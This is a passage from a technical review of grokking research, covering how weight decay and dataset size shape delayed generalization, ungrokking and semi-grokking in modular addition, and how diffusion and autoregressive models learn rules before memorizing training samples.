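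In this theory, keeping the generalizing features stable for addition modulo M takes about M × ln M examples, up to a constant factor, regardless of λ. Near this threshold, however, the learning rate can affect which solution the network reaches as well as the grokking time. With 20% of the sums modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the generalizing solution, while 0.005 led to a memorizing one. Tian argues that both solutions are stable there, and that larger steps can carry the network out of the region around the generalizing one.

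Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, extend the contraction law by adding the noise from training on small batches. For batches of b examples, their delay is approximately

A/(ηλ) + B/(bλ) + C/λ²

where A contains the logarithm of the norm ratio, and B and C are corrections that depend on the task and weakly on the batch size. Only the leading term depends on η. If the corrections are positive, they flatten the dependence on the learning rate and steepen the dependence on weight decay. That could help to explain an exponent for η as shallow as Kataria's, though not the steep one that Truong and colleagues found. The theory assumes small learning rates and large batches, and it covers Adam with the weight penalty included in the gradient. AdamW applies the two separately, so the formula may not carry over to most of the experiments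 above.

### Too little and too much weight decay

None of Truong and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 0.01 generalized before training stopped at 15,000 steps. If the norm had to shrink by about as much as in the successful runs, the formula gives a delay of roughly 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and a million at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01, the squared norm had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877 and was shrinking at about 70% of the simple rate, so these networks may well have been on their way to generalizing. The researchers attribute the failures to the lack of a gap between the norm at fitting and the final norm, but the final norm in these unfinished runs is just the norm when training stopped.

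Verma located a similar boundary more precisely, using 210 runs of fixed length. Almost no networks grokked when λ was well below 0.016, and nearly all did by λ = 0.1. This boundary depends on the training length. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, training ten times as long should lower the boundary from 0.016 to about 0.0016.

Excessive weight decay causes a different failure, which longer training may not fix. A network needs weights of some minimum size to give confident answers. For plain gradient descent, we can estimate when the penalty is too heavy by comparing total losses. A network with all its weights at zero has no penalty and gives 97 answers equal probability, so its total loss is a cross-entropy of ln 97, or about 4.6. The generalizing solution that AdamW found at λ = 1 had a squared norm P² of 266, for which the penalty (λ/2) × P² alone is 133. Shrinking the weights to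 zero would therefore give a lower total loss. In all ten runs of plain gradient descent at λ = 1, the weights collapsed to almost zero before the network fitted its training data.

AdamW tolerates much stronger weight decay because it rescales the gradient but not the decay, and so does not minimize the same total loss. Even with AdamW, the decay can be too strong. The contraction law predicts a shorter delay at λ = 2 than at λ = 1, but only three of ten runs generalized at λ = 2, after about 44,000 steps, and none did at λ = 5. Verma's networks generalized quickly at λ = 2 and collapsed at λ = 10. They used LayerNorm, which may have let them work with smaller weights. A weight decay that is too strong for one network can be close to the best value for another.

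### How this moves the observed threshold

The efficiency theory predicts that D_crit does not depend on weight decay, but the smallest dataset that generalizes within a given budget does. As an illustration, take addition modulo 113 with a weight decay of 1, where generalization took about 10,000 epochs on 3,830 sums and 18 million on 1,532. Assume that time follows a power law between these two points, falls as D^(−2) on larger datasets, as in Kataria's fit, and is proportional to 1/λ throughout. A budget of 40,000 epochs then gives:

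| Weight decay (λ) | Time to generalize on 3,830 sums | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 epochs | 3,200 sums |
| 0.1 | 100,000 epochs | 6,100 sums |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 epochs | None |

At λ = 0.01, the network would need about 19,000 sums by this calculation, but the whole addition table has only 12,769. D_crit is the same at every weight decay, somewhere below 1,500 sums, but an experimenter relying on the observed thresholds would conclude that weaker weight decay nearly doubles it and then prevents generalization altogether. Training ten times as long at λ = 0.1 would bring the observed threshold back to 3,200.

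Weight decay can also change the dataset size at which the grokking delay disappears, regardless of the training budget. In Truong and colleagues' runs, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1 nearly doubled the time to fit the data and cut the delay to a twelfth of its length. The delay also shrinks as the dataset grows, so with stronger weight decay it should reach zero at a smaller dataset size, as long as the network can still fit its training data.

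## Ungrokking, semi-grokking and other tests near the critical size

The efficiency threshold, D_crit, is hard to find by training from random weights, because generalization near it can take millions of epochs. Varma and colleagues instead started from a network that already generalized and continued training it on fewer examples. If D_crit exists, such a network should go back to memorizing once its dataset is small enough. They named this effect ungrokking and predicted it from the theory before they looked for it.

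Ungrokking is a strong test of the efficiency theory because other explanations of grokking give little reason to expect it. If grokking is slow only because the rule is hard to find, a network that has found the rule should keep it. Learning speed doesn't explain ungrokking either, because a network that gets every training example right has almost no error left to make it learn something else. In the efficiency theory, weight decay keeps acting even when there is almost no error, and on a small enough dataset it favors the lookup table.

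Semi-grokking, delayed generalization that stops at middling test accuracy, is a weaker test of the theory. The theory allows the best network near D_crit to be either a single circuit or a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits, depending on how logits grow with the norm. Varma and colleagues found semi-grokking, but its absence would not have contradicted the theory.

### Retraining a grokked network on fewer sums

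Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113, then continued training on a subset and tested on the rest. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy stayed high with larger subsets but fell to nearly zero with small ones. Their most detailed runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds at each size. Test accuracy of about 70% appeared with subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums.

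That range roughly agrees with the earlier estimate of 500 to 1,000 examples, which was based on parameter norms. The two estimates come from different measurements, so their agreement is good evidence that ungrokking depends on efficiency.

They also repeated the retraining with a range of weight decays. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly, as the theory predicts. Weight decay matters much more when networks start from random weights. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the share of runs that grokked from 27% to 90%. Those runs had to learn the rule within a fixed training budget, whereas a retrained network has already learned it.

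Nine other tasks, including modular arithmetic and combining shuffles, gave similar but less uniform results. After 100,000 more training steps on a subset of the data, test accuracy had dropped in many cases, often to nearly 0%. On most tasks, the subset size at which it dropped did not depend on weight decay. The exceptions may be real, or the networks with weak weight decay may have needed more than 100,000 steps.

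All the test sums had been training examples in the first stage, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from losing stored answers rather than the rule. Lost stored answers are unlikely to be the main cause, because networks trained on large parts of the table get nearly all of their logits from the cosine rule. Stored answers also wouldn't explain why accuracy on the removed sums survived long retraining on the larger subsets. Still, keeping some sums out of both stages would make the test cleaner.

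No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the retraining experiment.

### How ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting

Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Singh and colleagues saw an ordinary case when they took a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained it on addition modulo 107. It quickly generalized to the new task and lost the old one almost at once. The tasks conflict because the same sum can have different answers. For example, 60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113 but 13 modulo 107.

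The smaller dataset used in ungrokking contains only sums that the network already answers correctly, so nothing in it contradicts the rule the network has learned. Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting about which they can make more specific predictions. They predict that removing examples is enough to cause it, that it happens only below a particular dataset size, and that the amount of forgetting does not depend on weight decay.

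### How sharp the change is

Test accuracy in the retrained networks rose smoothly with dataset size, through intermediate values, although Varma and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a phase transition. They also estimated how much of the correct answer's logit came from the cosine rule and how much from memorization. The ratio of the two rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude.

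This gives a rough check on κ, the parameter in their two-circuit model that sets how fast logits grow with the norm. If the squared norm of the memorizing solution is proportional to dataset size D, as in the earlier toy calculation, the ratio of generalizing to memorizing weight should grow as D^(κ/(2−κ)), or D^1.5 for the κ of 1.2 used in their simulation. A millionfold change in that ratio between 390 and 1,494 sums requires an exponent of about 10, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.8. At that value, the best network is still a mixture, but the balance shifts quickly with dataset size, which fits a smooth, steep curve.

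The estimate depends on the accuracy of the logit measurements, which Varma and colleagues say tend to overstate the generalizing circuit's logit and understate the memorizing circuit's. The ratio also becomes extreme when either logit is close to zero.

### Semi-grokking from random weights

To look for semi-grokking, they had to return to random starting weights and accept the long wait. Semi-grokking was also hard to find because random seeds change the efficiency of both circuits, so each run has its own threshold, and because test accuracy is so sensitive to the balance between the circuits that few runs should end with intermediate accuracy. They therefore trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 sums, somewhat above their estimate of D_crit. They hoped that chance would give some runs an unusually inefficient rule or an unusually efficient lookup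 table, making the two evenly matched.

At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended at middling test accuracy. In one of them, test accuracy spiked briefly several times before settling at 83%, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The spikes and fluctuations are unexplained. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several different levels, before generalizing perfectly.

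The figure of 6 depends on when training stopped. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully, and many of the runs that had not generalized at all would have done so at least partly. The runs therefore show that networks can stay at middling accuracy for a very long time, but not that any of them would stay there permanently.

The run on 1,532 sums shows how long these pauses can be:

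| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | Test accuracy rose to about 55% |
| 8 to 18 million | Test accuracy stayed there |
| 18 million | The parameter norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100% |
| 32 million | Test loss rose, for unknown reasons |

They suggest that the network first found an inefficient version of the rule, which was about as efficient as the lookup table. Ten million epochs later, it found a more efficient version that took longer to learn. The sudden drop in norm supports this, because a more efficient circuit needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits.

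In the toy calculation, a lookup table for 1,532 sums has a norm of about 43. A rule evenly matched with it would need the same norm, well above the usual 27 to 33 for generalizing networks. The first version would therefore have to be unusually inefficient. Varma told Filan that the efficiencies of successive circuits differ enough for the switches to show in test accuracy. He added that this switching would not happen if gradient descent always found the best solution.

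They picked this single run by hand and offer the explanation as speculation. Comparing the cosine frequencies the network used before and after epoch 18 million would test it directly.

### Semi-grokking in smaller networks

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the only clear independent report of semi-grokking, in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with widths from 32 to 64, datasets of 2,000 to 4,000 sums, and 11 seeds for each combination. At width 64, final test accuracy was middling with 2,000 to 3,000 sums and nearly perfect with 3,000. At width 32, nearly perfect accuracy required 4,000 sums. At every width, accuracy was middling over a range of about 1,000 sums.

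Most of this evidence is averaged over seeds, and an average can't distinguish semi-grokking from a mixture of successes and failures. If six of 11 networks reached 100% and the other five stayed at 0%, the average would be 55% even though no network had semi-grokked. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting one run, at width 32 with 3,000 sums, that paused at several levels of accuracy.

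Their critical sizes are also observed thresholds, since they come from accuracy at the end of training. Smaller networks generalize more slowly, as Song and Ye found for modular division, so part of the effect of width may come from stopping too early. (A further trap is that Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that start from random weights and never generalize. They did not retrain grokked networks on less data.)

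Their main contribution is to combine efficiency with capacity. They measured capacity by training on random labels for all 12,769 sums, giving a + b and b + a the same label so that the network could use the same shortcut as in real addition. Wider networks stored more labels and also needed fewer real sums to grok. With a fixed dataset that is small enough, Huang and colleagues therefore expect a growing network to pass through several regimes:

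- A very narrow network can't store all the examples. It memorizes some of them, then starts to learn the rule, and training and test accuracy rise together.
- A somewhat wider network can store everything and only memorizes.
- A still wider network semi-grokks, and the widest ones grok fully.

Test accuracy should rise, fall and rise again as the network gets wider, and they found this pattern on small datasets. With 3,000 examples, the dip became more pronounced when they replaced a + b with (a + b)², which they take to be a harder rule that needs more data. In the narrowest networks, the parameter norm usually grew during generalization, which suggests that these networks learned the rule because it reduced their remaining training error, not because it required a smaller norm. Results at width 8 varied a lot between seeds.

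### Different thresholds from different starting points

The main difficulty for the efficiency theory is that the two experiments of Varma and colleagues disagree. Retrained networks had about 70% test accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 sums, but networks trained from random weights needed around 2,000 to do as well.

Incomplete training probably accounts for part of the gap. The run on 1,532 sums eventually reached 100%, so a lack of data alone can't explain why a network with 2,000 sums was stuck at 70%.

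Another likely cause is that training from random weights on little data finds worse circuits. In the toy calculation, a rule with a norm of 49 instead of the usual 27 to 33 would have its threshold at 2,000 sums. This would explain the whole gap only if the rule found from random weights had a norm 40–60% larger than the rule in the retrained networks. Norms ordinarily vary by only about 20% between generalizing networks, but those networks had trained on much more data, which may make better circuits easier to find.

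Differences between versions of the rule can't fully explain the result, because retrained networks had the lower training loss even on datasets so small that they had lost the rule. The starting point therefore affects memorization too. Varma suggested a possible reason to Filan. Networks that memorize and then generalize keep much of their norm in the same weights, far more than expected by chance, probably because both solutions build on weights that happened to start large. A network's starting weights may therefore shape its lookup table as well as its rule.

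A third possibility is hysteresis, in which a system stays in its current state even after another has become better. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, show how weight decay can cause this in a three-layer linear network. Learning a feature to strength s adds a weight penalty proportional to s^(2/3), but at first reduces the error only in proportion to s. When s is small, the penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so learning a little of the feature raises the total loss, even if learning all of it would lower the loss.

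In one experiment, a network with 170 weights took about 10 epochs to reach the better state from random weights. When it started in a worse state, prepared with stronger weight decay, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs. It escaped because of the noise from training on small batches, and the time it took to escape grew exponentially as the learning rate was lowered.

This shows that weight decay can make the outcome depend on history for a very long time. It explains the gap between 800 and 2,000 sums less convincingly, because Ersoy and Wiesner varied weight decay rather than dataset size, and their linear network could not memorize its training sample. In addition, Varma and colleagues trained on full batches, which removes the noise that drives the escape, yet their networks still changed state after millions of epochs.

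Hysteresis could affect the retrained networks too, by keeping them using the rule below the true D_crit. One test would be to take an ungrokked network and add training examples back a few at a time. If it returns to the rule at about the dataset size at which it stopped using it, there is a single threshold. If it needs many more examples, the difference between the two sizes measures the hysteresis.

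For now, D_crit is best treated as a property of a particular pair of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Retraining probably gives a better estimate of D_crit for the most efficient pair than training from random weights does, because the retrained networks reach a lower loss. A threshold measured from random weights also depends on which circuits training found and how long it lasted. The number of examples alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a new network will generalize.

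### Mixtures and all-or-nothing outcomes

Near the threshold in modular addition, networks kept changing long after they had fitted the training data, and many spent millions of epochs partway between memorizing and generalizing. In Nguyen and Reddy's in-context learning task, by contrast, networks trained from nearly every seed either learned to copy early or never did.

The final accuracies differ less than this suggests. Only 6 of the 200 runs on modular addition clearly ended with intermediate accuracy, so final accuracy alone could easily be mistaken for an all-or-nothing split. The timing of the changes is more informative. Late changes are common in modular addition, where strong weight decay keeps pushing the weights toward a smaller norm, but rare in the in-context task, where weight decay is almost zero.

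Retraining gives the clearest evidence of stable mixtures, because it produces intermediate accuracy at predictable dataset sizes, without depending on a favorable random seed. Varma and colleagues therefore expect semi-grokking on other tasks where retraining had this result, but they looked for it directly only in modular addition.

### Generalizing below the observed threshold

A network can also start with an advantage if it learns from a teacher that has already grokked. With such a teacher, the student network of Singh and colleagues generalized from about 2,300 sums, which is below the threshold they observed but not necessarily below D_crit.

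They also continued training the grokked network itself on the new modulus, 107. With the teacher's help, it kept its accuracy on the old task and performed well on the new one with as little as 10% of the sums, or about 1,145. This is still slightly above the 800 to 1,000 sums at which retrained networks reach middling accuracy, so it fits the idea that a network that already has suitable circuits can generalize almost down to the efficiency threshold. On datasets below the threshold that Singh and colleagues had observed, accuracy on the new modulus stalled at around 92% before jumping to 100% at about 28,000 steps. This stall is much like the pauses in semi-grokking.

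In another experiment, a larger network was trained on both moduli at once. With ordinary training, it failed to generalize when either dataset was too small. When it learned only from two grokked teachers, it generalized with 25% of the sums for the second modulus, but did not reach perfect accuracy. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the second teacher, which had learned from too little data.

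### Late collapse on the original dataset

Generalization can also deteriorate when the training set stays the same size. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits without weight decay, after multiplying its starting weights by eight. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and fell to about 50% by 10 million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. They call this late drop in test accuracy "anti-grokking".

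Their abstract overstates the result by describing a collapse back to chance. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on the digits and less than 1% on the sums, so both networks kept much of their ability to generalize.

The efficiency theory does not predict the collapse on the digits, because it relies on weight decay to keep a network at the efficient solution, and this run had none. The collapse does not refute the theory either. A companion run with a weight decay of 0.01 fits the theory fairly well, since the digit network's accuracy fell only a little after its peak and then stayed close to it.

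The fall in accuracy on modular addition is harder to interpret because Prakash and Martin do not state the weight decay they used. If it was zero, this case also lies outside the theory. If it was the usual value of 1, the result would be a problem for the theory, because the network had enough data to grok and then lost accuracy while training on the same data.

Their measurements suggest that the transformer still had the rule after the collapse, rather than simply swapping it for a lookup table. Other components had apparently grown more than the rule and interfered with it. A network that uses the cosine rule concentrates its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents inputs, at a few frequencies. The strongest frequencies were the same before and after the collapse, but their share of the embeddings' energy fell from 89% to 12%. Meanwhile, the part of the logits that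 follows the rule became several times larger. In ungrokking, by contrast, the rule's share of the logits shrinks relative to the lookup table's as the dataset gets smaller.

Prakash and Martin blame the collapse on a small number of abnormally large weights. They detect these by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and looking for eigenvalues too large for a random matrix. They found no such eigenvalues at peak accuracy and an average of about five per layer in the collapsed transformer. But the digit network trained with weight decay also developed a few, and its accuracy barely fell, so their presence alone doesn't cause a collapse. Rounding errors in softmax, which can stall grokking without weight decay, are unlikely to be the cause on the digits because the network used squared error and high-precision arithmetic.

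Removing weight decay doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a transformer that had grokked a bracket-matching task lost only 0.009 in accuracy when it continued training without weight decay. But on the digits, the collapse took up to ten times as many steps as reaching peak accuracy, so a short continuation could easily end before a collapse.

The late collapse also complicates Filan's proposed test of retraining on ever smaller datasets without weight decay. A fall in test accuracy alone would not show a critical dataset size. The experiment would need a control network trained for just as long on the original dataset, and only an earlier or deeper fall on the smaller datasets would be evidence of a threshold.

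## Generative models that generalize first and memorize later

Networks trained on modular arithmetic rarely get worse after they generalize, but generative models normally do, because a model that has learned the rule perfectly can still lower its training loss by copying its training examples.

A diffusion model trains on pictures with noise added. Each training step mixes a training image x with random Gaussian noise ξ:

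noisy image = e^(−t) × x + √Δ × ξ, with Δ = 1 − e^(−2t)

Here t sets the amount of noise and Δ is its variance. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. For a finite training set, the best possible prediction averages over the training images that could have produced the noisy one. Each image gets a weight proportional to e^(−distance²/2Δ), where distance is measured between the noisy image and the shrunken training image. At low noise the nearest image gets nearly all the weight. With Δ = 0.02, for example, an image at a squared distance of 1.0 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one at 1.4. The last steps of generation therefore move every picture onto a training image, so a network at the exact minimum of its training loss can only generate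 copies of its training images.

### Measuring both times on faces

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets, a standard convolutional design for generating images, on 32 × 32 pixel grayscale faces. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better pictures. They defined generalization time as the point where FID stopped falling. To measure memorization, they counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

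By these measures, the model took 100,000 steps to generalize regardless of dataset size, and 300 steps per training face to memorize. The loss on held-out faces began to rise somewhat before the first copies appeared, and the time at which it began to rise was also proportional to dataset size. On synthetic data, the model generalized and memorized much sooner with the Adam optimizer, but the memorization time was still proportional to dataset size.

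In networks of 1, 4 and 16 million weights, the time needed to generalize and the time needed to memorize were both inversely proportional to the network's width. The dataset size at which the two times are equal, roughly 330 faces, therefore hardly changes with width. If capacity set this threshold, it should have moved a great deal when the number of weights rose sixteenfold.

Bonnaire and colleagues expect a model-dependent capacity threshold at some larger dataset size, beyond which even infinite training would not lead to memorization. They did not locate this threshold for the faces, but they found the smallest dataset that gave no copies after one, three and eight times the generalization time. This size rose with longer training, as a threshold measured after finite training should. Under the linear law, the three sizes would be about 330, 1,000 and 2,700 faces. Their largest run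 used 32,768 faces, and its training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps. The linear law predicts that copying starts at about 9.8 million steps for that dataset. The run went only slightly past that point, too little to show whether the network would ever have memorized.

### How two timescales come out of one network

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues solved a simpler case, a network with a fixed random first layer of p hidden units. Only the output weights learn. The data are D random Gaussian examples in d dimensions, and the noise level is fixed. The derivation has three steps:

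1. The loss is a quadratic function of the output weights, so training splits into independent directions. The error in each direction shrinks as e^(−2Δλτd/p), where τ is training time. The eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the hidden units respond along that direction, averaged over the noisy training data.
2. The time to learn a direction is therefore proportional to p/(dΔλ), so directions with small eigenvalues take longest.
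3. When p is much larger than D, and D much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups, as below. Here v² is a constant set by the hidden units and the noise level.

| Number of directions | Size of eigenvalue | Time to learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Of order p/d | Of order 1/Δ | Training and test loss both fall |
| D | About v²p/D | About D/(dv²Δ) | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
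| All others | Small constant | – | None on either loss |

The first group of eigenvalues comes from the part of the hidden units' response that is linear in the input. Every sample from the distribution shares this structure, and for Gaussian data there is nothing else to learn. The second group comes from the nonlinear part, which behaves like separate random noise for each training example. Each example contributes only 1/D of the average, so these eigenvalues shrink as the dataset grows. The number of hidden units cancels out of both times, and the ratio of the two times is roughly D/d, up to a constant factor.

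The memorization time grows exactly linearly with D only in the limit of small D/p. The smallest eigenvalue in the second group is close to v²(1 − √(p/D))², so doubling D from p/100 to p/50 multiplies the memorization time by 2.2 instead of 2. Once D exceeds p, the network is not expressive enough to memorize the data, although a smaller gap between training and test loss remains.

This analysis assumes Gaussian data and fixed features. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found the same two groups of eigenvalues in the neural tangent kernel of U-Nets that do learn features. This kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on others. A penalty aimed at the second group suppressed memorization, which is good evidence that the corresponding directions cause it.

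However, a model's test loss can rise before the model starts copying training samples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) studies models in the "lazy" regime, where features stay nearly fixed, and finds an exponential gap in training time between fitting the training objective and reproducing training samples. Measuring memorization time from the losses may therefore give a much earlier time than counting copies.

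### Larger networks, text and a kernel argument

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently found the same linear growth. The networks had about half a billion weights and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small color photographs. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1%, for the largest dataset, to 100%. A fit to datasets of up to 2,048 images predicted the onset of copying at 16,384 images to within 12%. The linear growth also held for a model that fills in masked characters of text, trained on 64 to 1,024 passages.

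They also trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces each and generated pictures from the same starting noise. The two networks produced nearly identical pictures until memorization began, after which each network's pictures became more like its own training images. The pictures generated in the early phase therefore depend on the distribution of faces and very little on which faces were sampled.

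Their explanation covers a wider class of models than random features. At low noise, the training data form D separate clumps, each with 1/D of the probability. To copy, a model has to learn a small correction around every clump that points towards its center. In kernel regression, where each pattern is learned at a rate set by its eigenvalue, such a correction has an average eigenvalue of about σ^ν/D. This gives

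memorization time ≥ constant × D/σ^ν

where σ is the noise level and ν describes the smoothness of the kernel. For networks of ReLU units in the lazy regime ν is 1, so halving the noise doubles the bound. For random features ν is 2, and halving the noise quadruples it. The argument proves only a lower limit, but one-hidden-layer networks followed the predicted scaling in both D and σ, even when they learned features.

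### Memorizing before the rule is complete

Photographs don't come with a known rule, so Favero and colleagues also used strings from an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top expands into a short string of symbols, each of which expands again, and so on for L levels. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely expansions. Earlier work had found that learning every level takes about v × m^(L+1) training strings and a proportional number of steps.

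With v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3, a network needs 4,096 of the 262,144 possible strings. Networks trained on fewer produced grammatical output only once they were copying training strings. Those trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings got their error rate below 15% before they began copying.

Networks can also learn part of a grammar. With five levels and m = 3, by the formula, learning the lowest level takes 144 strings, the second 432, the third 1,296, the fourth 3,888 and the fifth 11,664. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the lowest levels and then memorized its training strings without ever learning the top two levels. Its output became consistent as a whole only when it reproduced those strings.

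On small datasets, the network learns this grammar too slowly and also has too few examples to learn its deeper rules. Stopping training early therefore prevents copying but doesn't make the output grammatical. The required data and training time grow together, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Parity rules

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) separate them better in *The two clocks and the innovation window* by using a rule whose difficulty they can adjust. Each image has 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. Their main network was a diffusion transformer with 16.5 million weights, trained for a million steps in batches of 256 images. They recorded the first step at which more than 90% of generated images obeyed the rule, and the first at which more than 10% were copies of training images.

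Memorization time was close to

T_mem ≈ 35 × D^1.14 steps

whatever the group size. Fits for single group sizes gave exponents from 1.05 to 1.25, a little steeper than the proportional growth in the other diffusion experiments. The time to learn the rule depended only slightly on dataset size but strongly on G. Setting the two times equal gives a rough speed threshold for each rule:

| Group size (G) | Steps to learn the rule | Dataset size at which memorizing takes as long |
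|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | About 10,000 | 140 |
| 4 | About 100,000 | 1,100 |

Each tenfold increase in learning time raises the threshold about 7.5-fold. The first two thresholds are extrapolations to very small datasets, where the fit may not hold. No network learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps.

Parity is harder to learn than a rule that fixes the total number of white pixels because parity depends on a product of G pixel values, whereas a count depends on a sum. The same network learned the count rule in around 1,000 steps even though it involves all 36 pixels, so the number of pixels in a rule doesn't determine its difficulty. Memorization time was similar for all these binary rules, but it depended on how the data were represented. In number puzzles such as Sudoku, when each possible digit had its own input instead of being coded as a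 shade of gray, the network in most cases didn't memorize before training ended.

A network could "learn the rule" here with only a lookup table of valid groups, so long as it did not memorize whole images. A group of six has only 32 valid patterns, and 4,096 training images contain 24,576 groups, so each pattern appears hundreds of times. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the valid groups in generated images had appeared in training. The novelty came from how the groups were combined, and about a billion combinations are possible.

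### The crossover for groups of six

For groups of six, the rule and the copies compete closely:

| Training images | Fitted steps before copying | Did the network learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 | No |
| 2,048 | 208,000 | No |
| 4,096 | 459,000 | In two of three runs |

The successful runs at 4,096 images took around 100,000 steps to learn the rule. At 1,024 images, copying begins at about that time, so comparing the speeds predicts failure. At 2,048 images, though, the network should have had roughly 100,000 steps to spare before copying began.

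One likely reason is that memorization starts to interfere before a tenth of the generated images are copies. Wang and colleagues saw generated images move closer to the training set well before that point, including images that were not copies. Chance may also play a part, since one run in three failed even with 4,096 images.

The threshold of about 4,000 images was observed in very few runs, and results on much larger datasets make it less certain. With 65,536 images, only one of three runs learned the rule. Copying can't have caused the two failures, because training lasted one million steps and the fit predicts memorization at about 11 million for that dataset. Adding data gives the network more time to learn the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will.

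The tenfold pattern from the easier rules would also have given a poor forecast. If it had continued to groups of six, learning the rule would have taken 10 million steps and the threshold would have been near 61,000 images.

### Models that generate one symbol at a time

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with autoregressive transformers, which predict each pixel from those before it. Generalization again came before memorization, but both came much sooner. Memorization time followed 2.1 × D^0.97, or about 6,700 steps at 4,096 images, nearly seventy times earlier than in the diffusion model. Once copying began, the share of copied images could reach 100% within a few thousand steps, whereas in the diffusion model it was still rising at the end of training.

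They suggest that noise protects the diffusion model from memorizing because the model trains on a slightly different version of an image each time, while an autoregressive model repeatedly trains on the same openings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

For groups of six, the autoregressive model learned the rule after 2,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the run. A separate fit for this group size puts memorization at about 9,300 steps. When the two times are this close, averages are a poor guide to whether a given run will learn the rule or memorize first.

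### What the lack of weight decay implies

The main diffusion runs used no weight decay, so the loss didn't penalize a large parameter norm. The efficiency theory relies on that penalty, so it can't explain why these networks learned the rule first or why they later memorized. A difference in learning speed can explain why the rule came first, but the later memorization needs another explanation.

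The reason is that learning the rule alone leaves some training loss that memorization can reduce. For groups of three, there are 2^24 valid images. An autoregressive model that had learned only the rule would give them all equal probability, for a loss of 24 bits per training image. A model that had memorized 4,096 training images could give each a probability of 1/4,096, for a loss of 12 bits. Doubling the dataset reduces this 12-bit advantage by only one bit.

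In Nguyen and Reddy's account of the speed threshold, by contrast, whichever solution comes first removes the error needed to learn the other. Here, a network can still memorize after learning the rule, although early memorization can stop it from learning the rule.

These results are compatible with the efficiency theory, because a strong enough penalty on the norm could still outweigh the lower loss from memorizing, as in the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. The autoregressive networks give some support for this. Raising their weight decay from the usual 0.01 to 0.3 delayed memorization more than rule learning, while values of 1 and above slowed both.

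In the diffusion model, weight decays of up to 0.05 had little effect on memorization time. But most of those values were too weak to test whether penalizing the weights can prevent copying. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.001, the decay by itself would shrink the weights by less than 5% in 459,000 steps. The targeted penalty of Urfin and colleagues is better evidence that penalizing the weights can work.

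### Learning rate and batch size

A large learning rate might prevent memorization in another way. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a narrow minimum, because each step overshoots. The copying solution has a narrow minimum because it changes abruptly between training examples. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) uses this to prove, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, that a large enough learning rate prevents full memorization.

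Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, compared learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004 in U-Nets trained on small photographs. Raising the rate sped up memorization less than proportionally and improved the best picture quality the network reached before memorizing. The proof concerns where training ends, so it doesn't directly explain this earlier benefit. For the parity rule with groups of six, the network learned the rule earliest and memorized earliest at an intermediate rate of 0.0001, and it failed to learn the rule at rates of 0.001 and above.

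The papers disagree more seriously about the effect of batch size, and nobody has yet explained why. Favero and colleagues found that memorization took about the same number of steps with small batches as with the full dataset, which agrees with the full-batch runs of Bonnaire and colleagues. Marion and Wu found that the number of steps was inversely proportional to batch size for batches of 16 to 128 images, so their networks memorized after training on each image a fixed number of times. If the dataset and the batch size both quadruple, memorization should take four times as many steps according to the first result and the same number according to the second.

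Even generalization time is hard to capture in a single number. Marion and Wu saw picture quality improve, get worse and improve again while the training loss was low, whether they compared the pictures with training or test images. They could not explain this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

### Do practical models stop in time?

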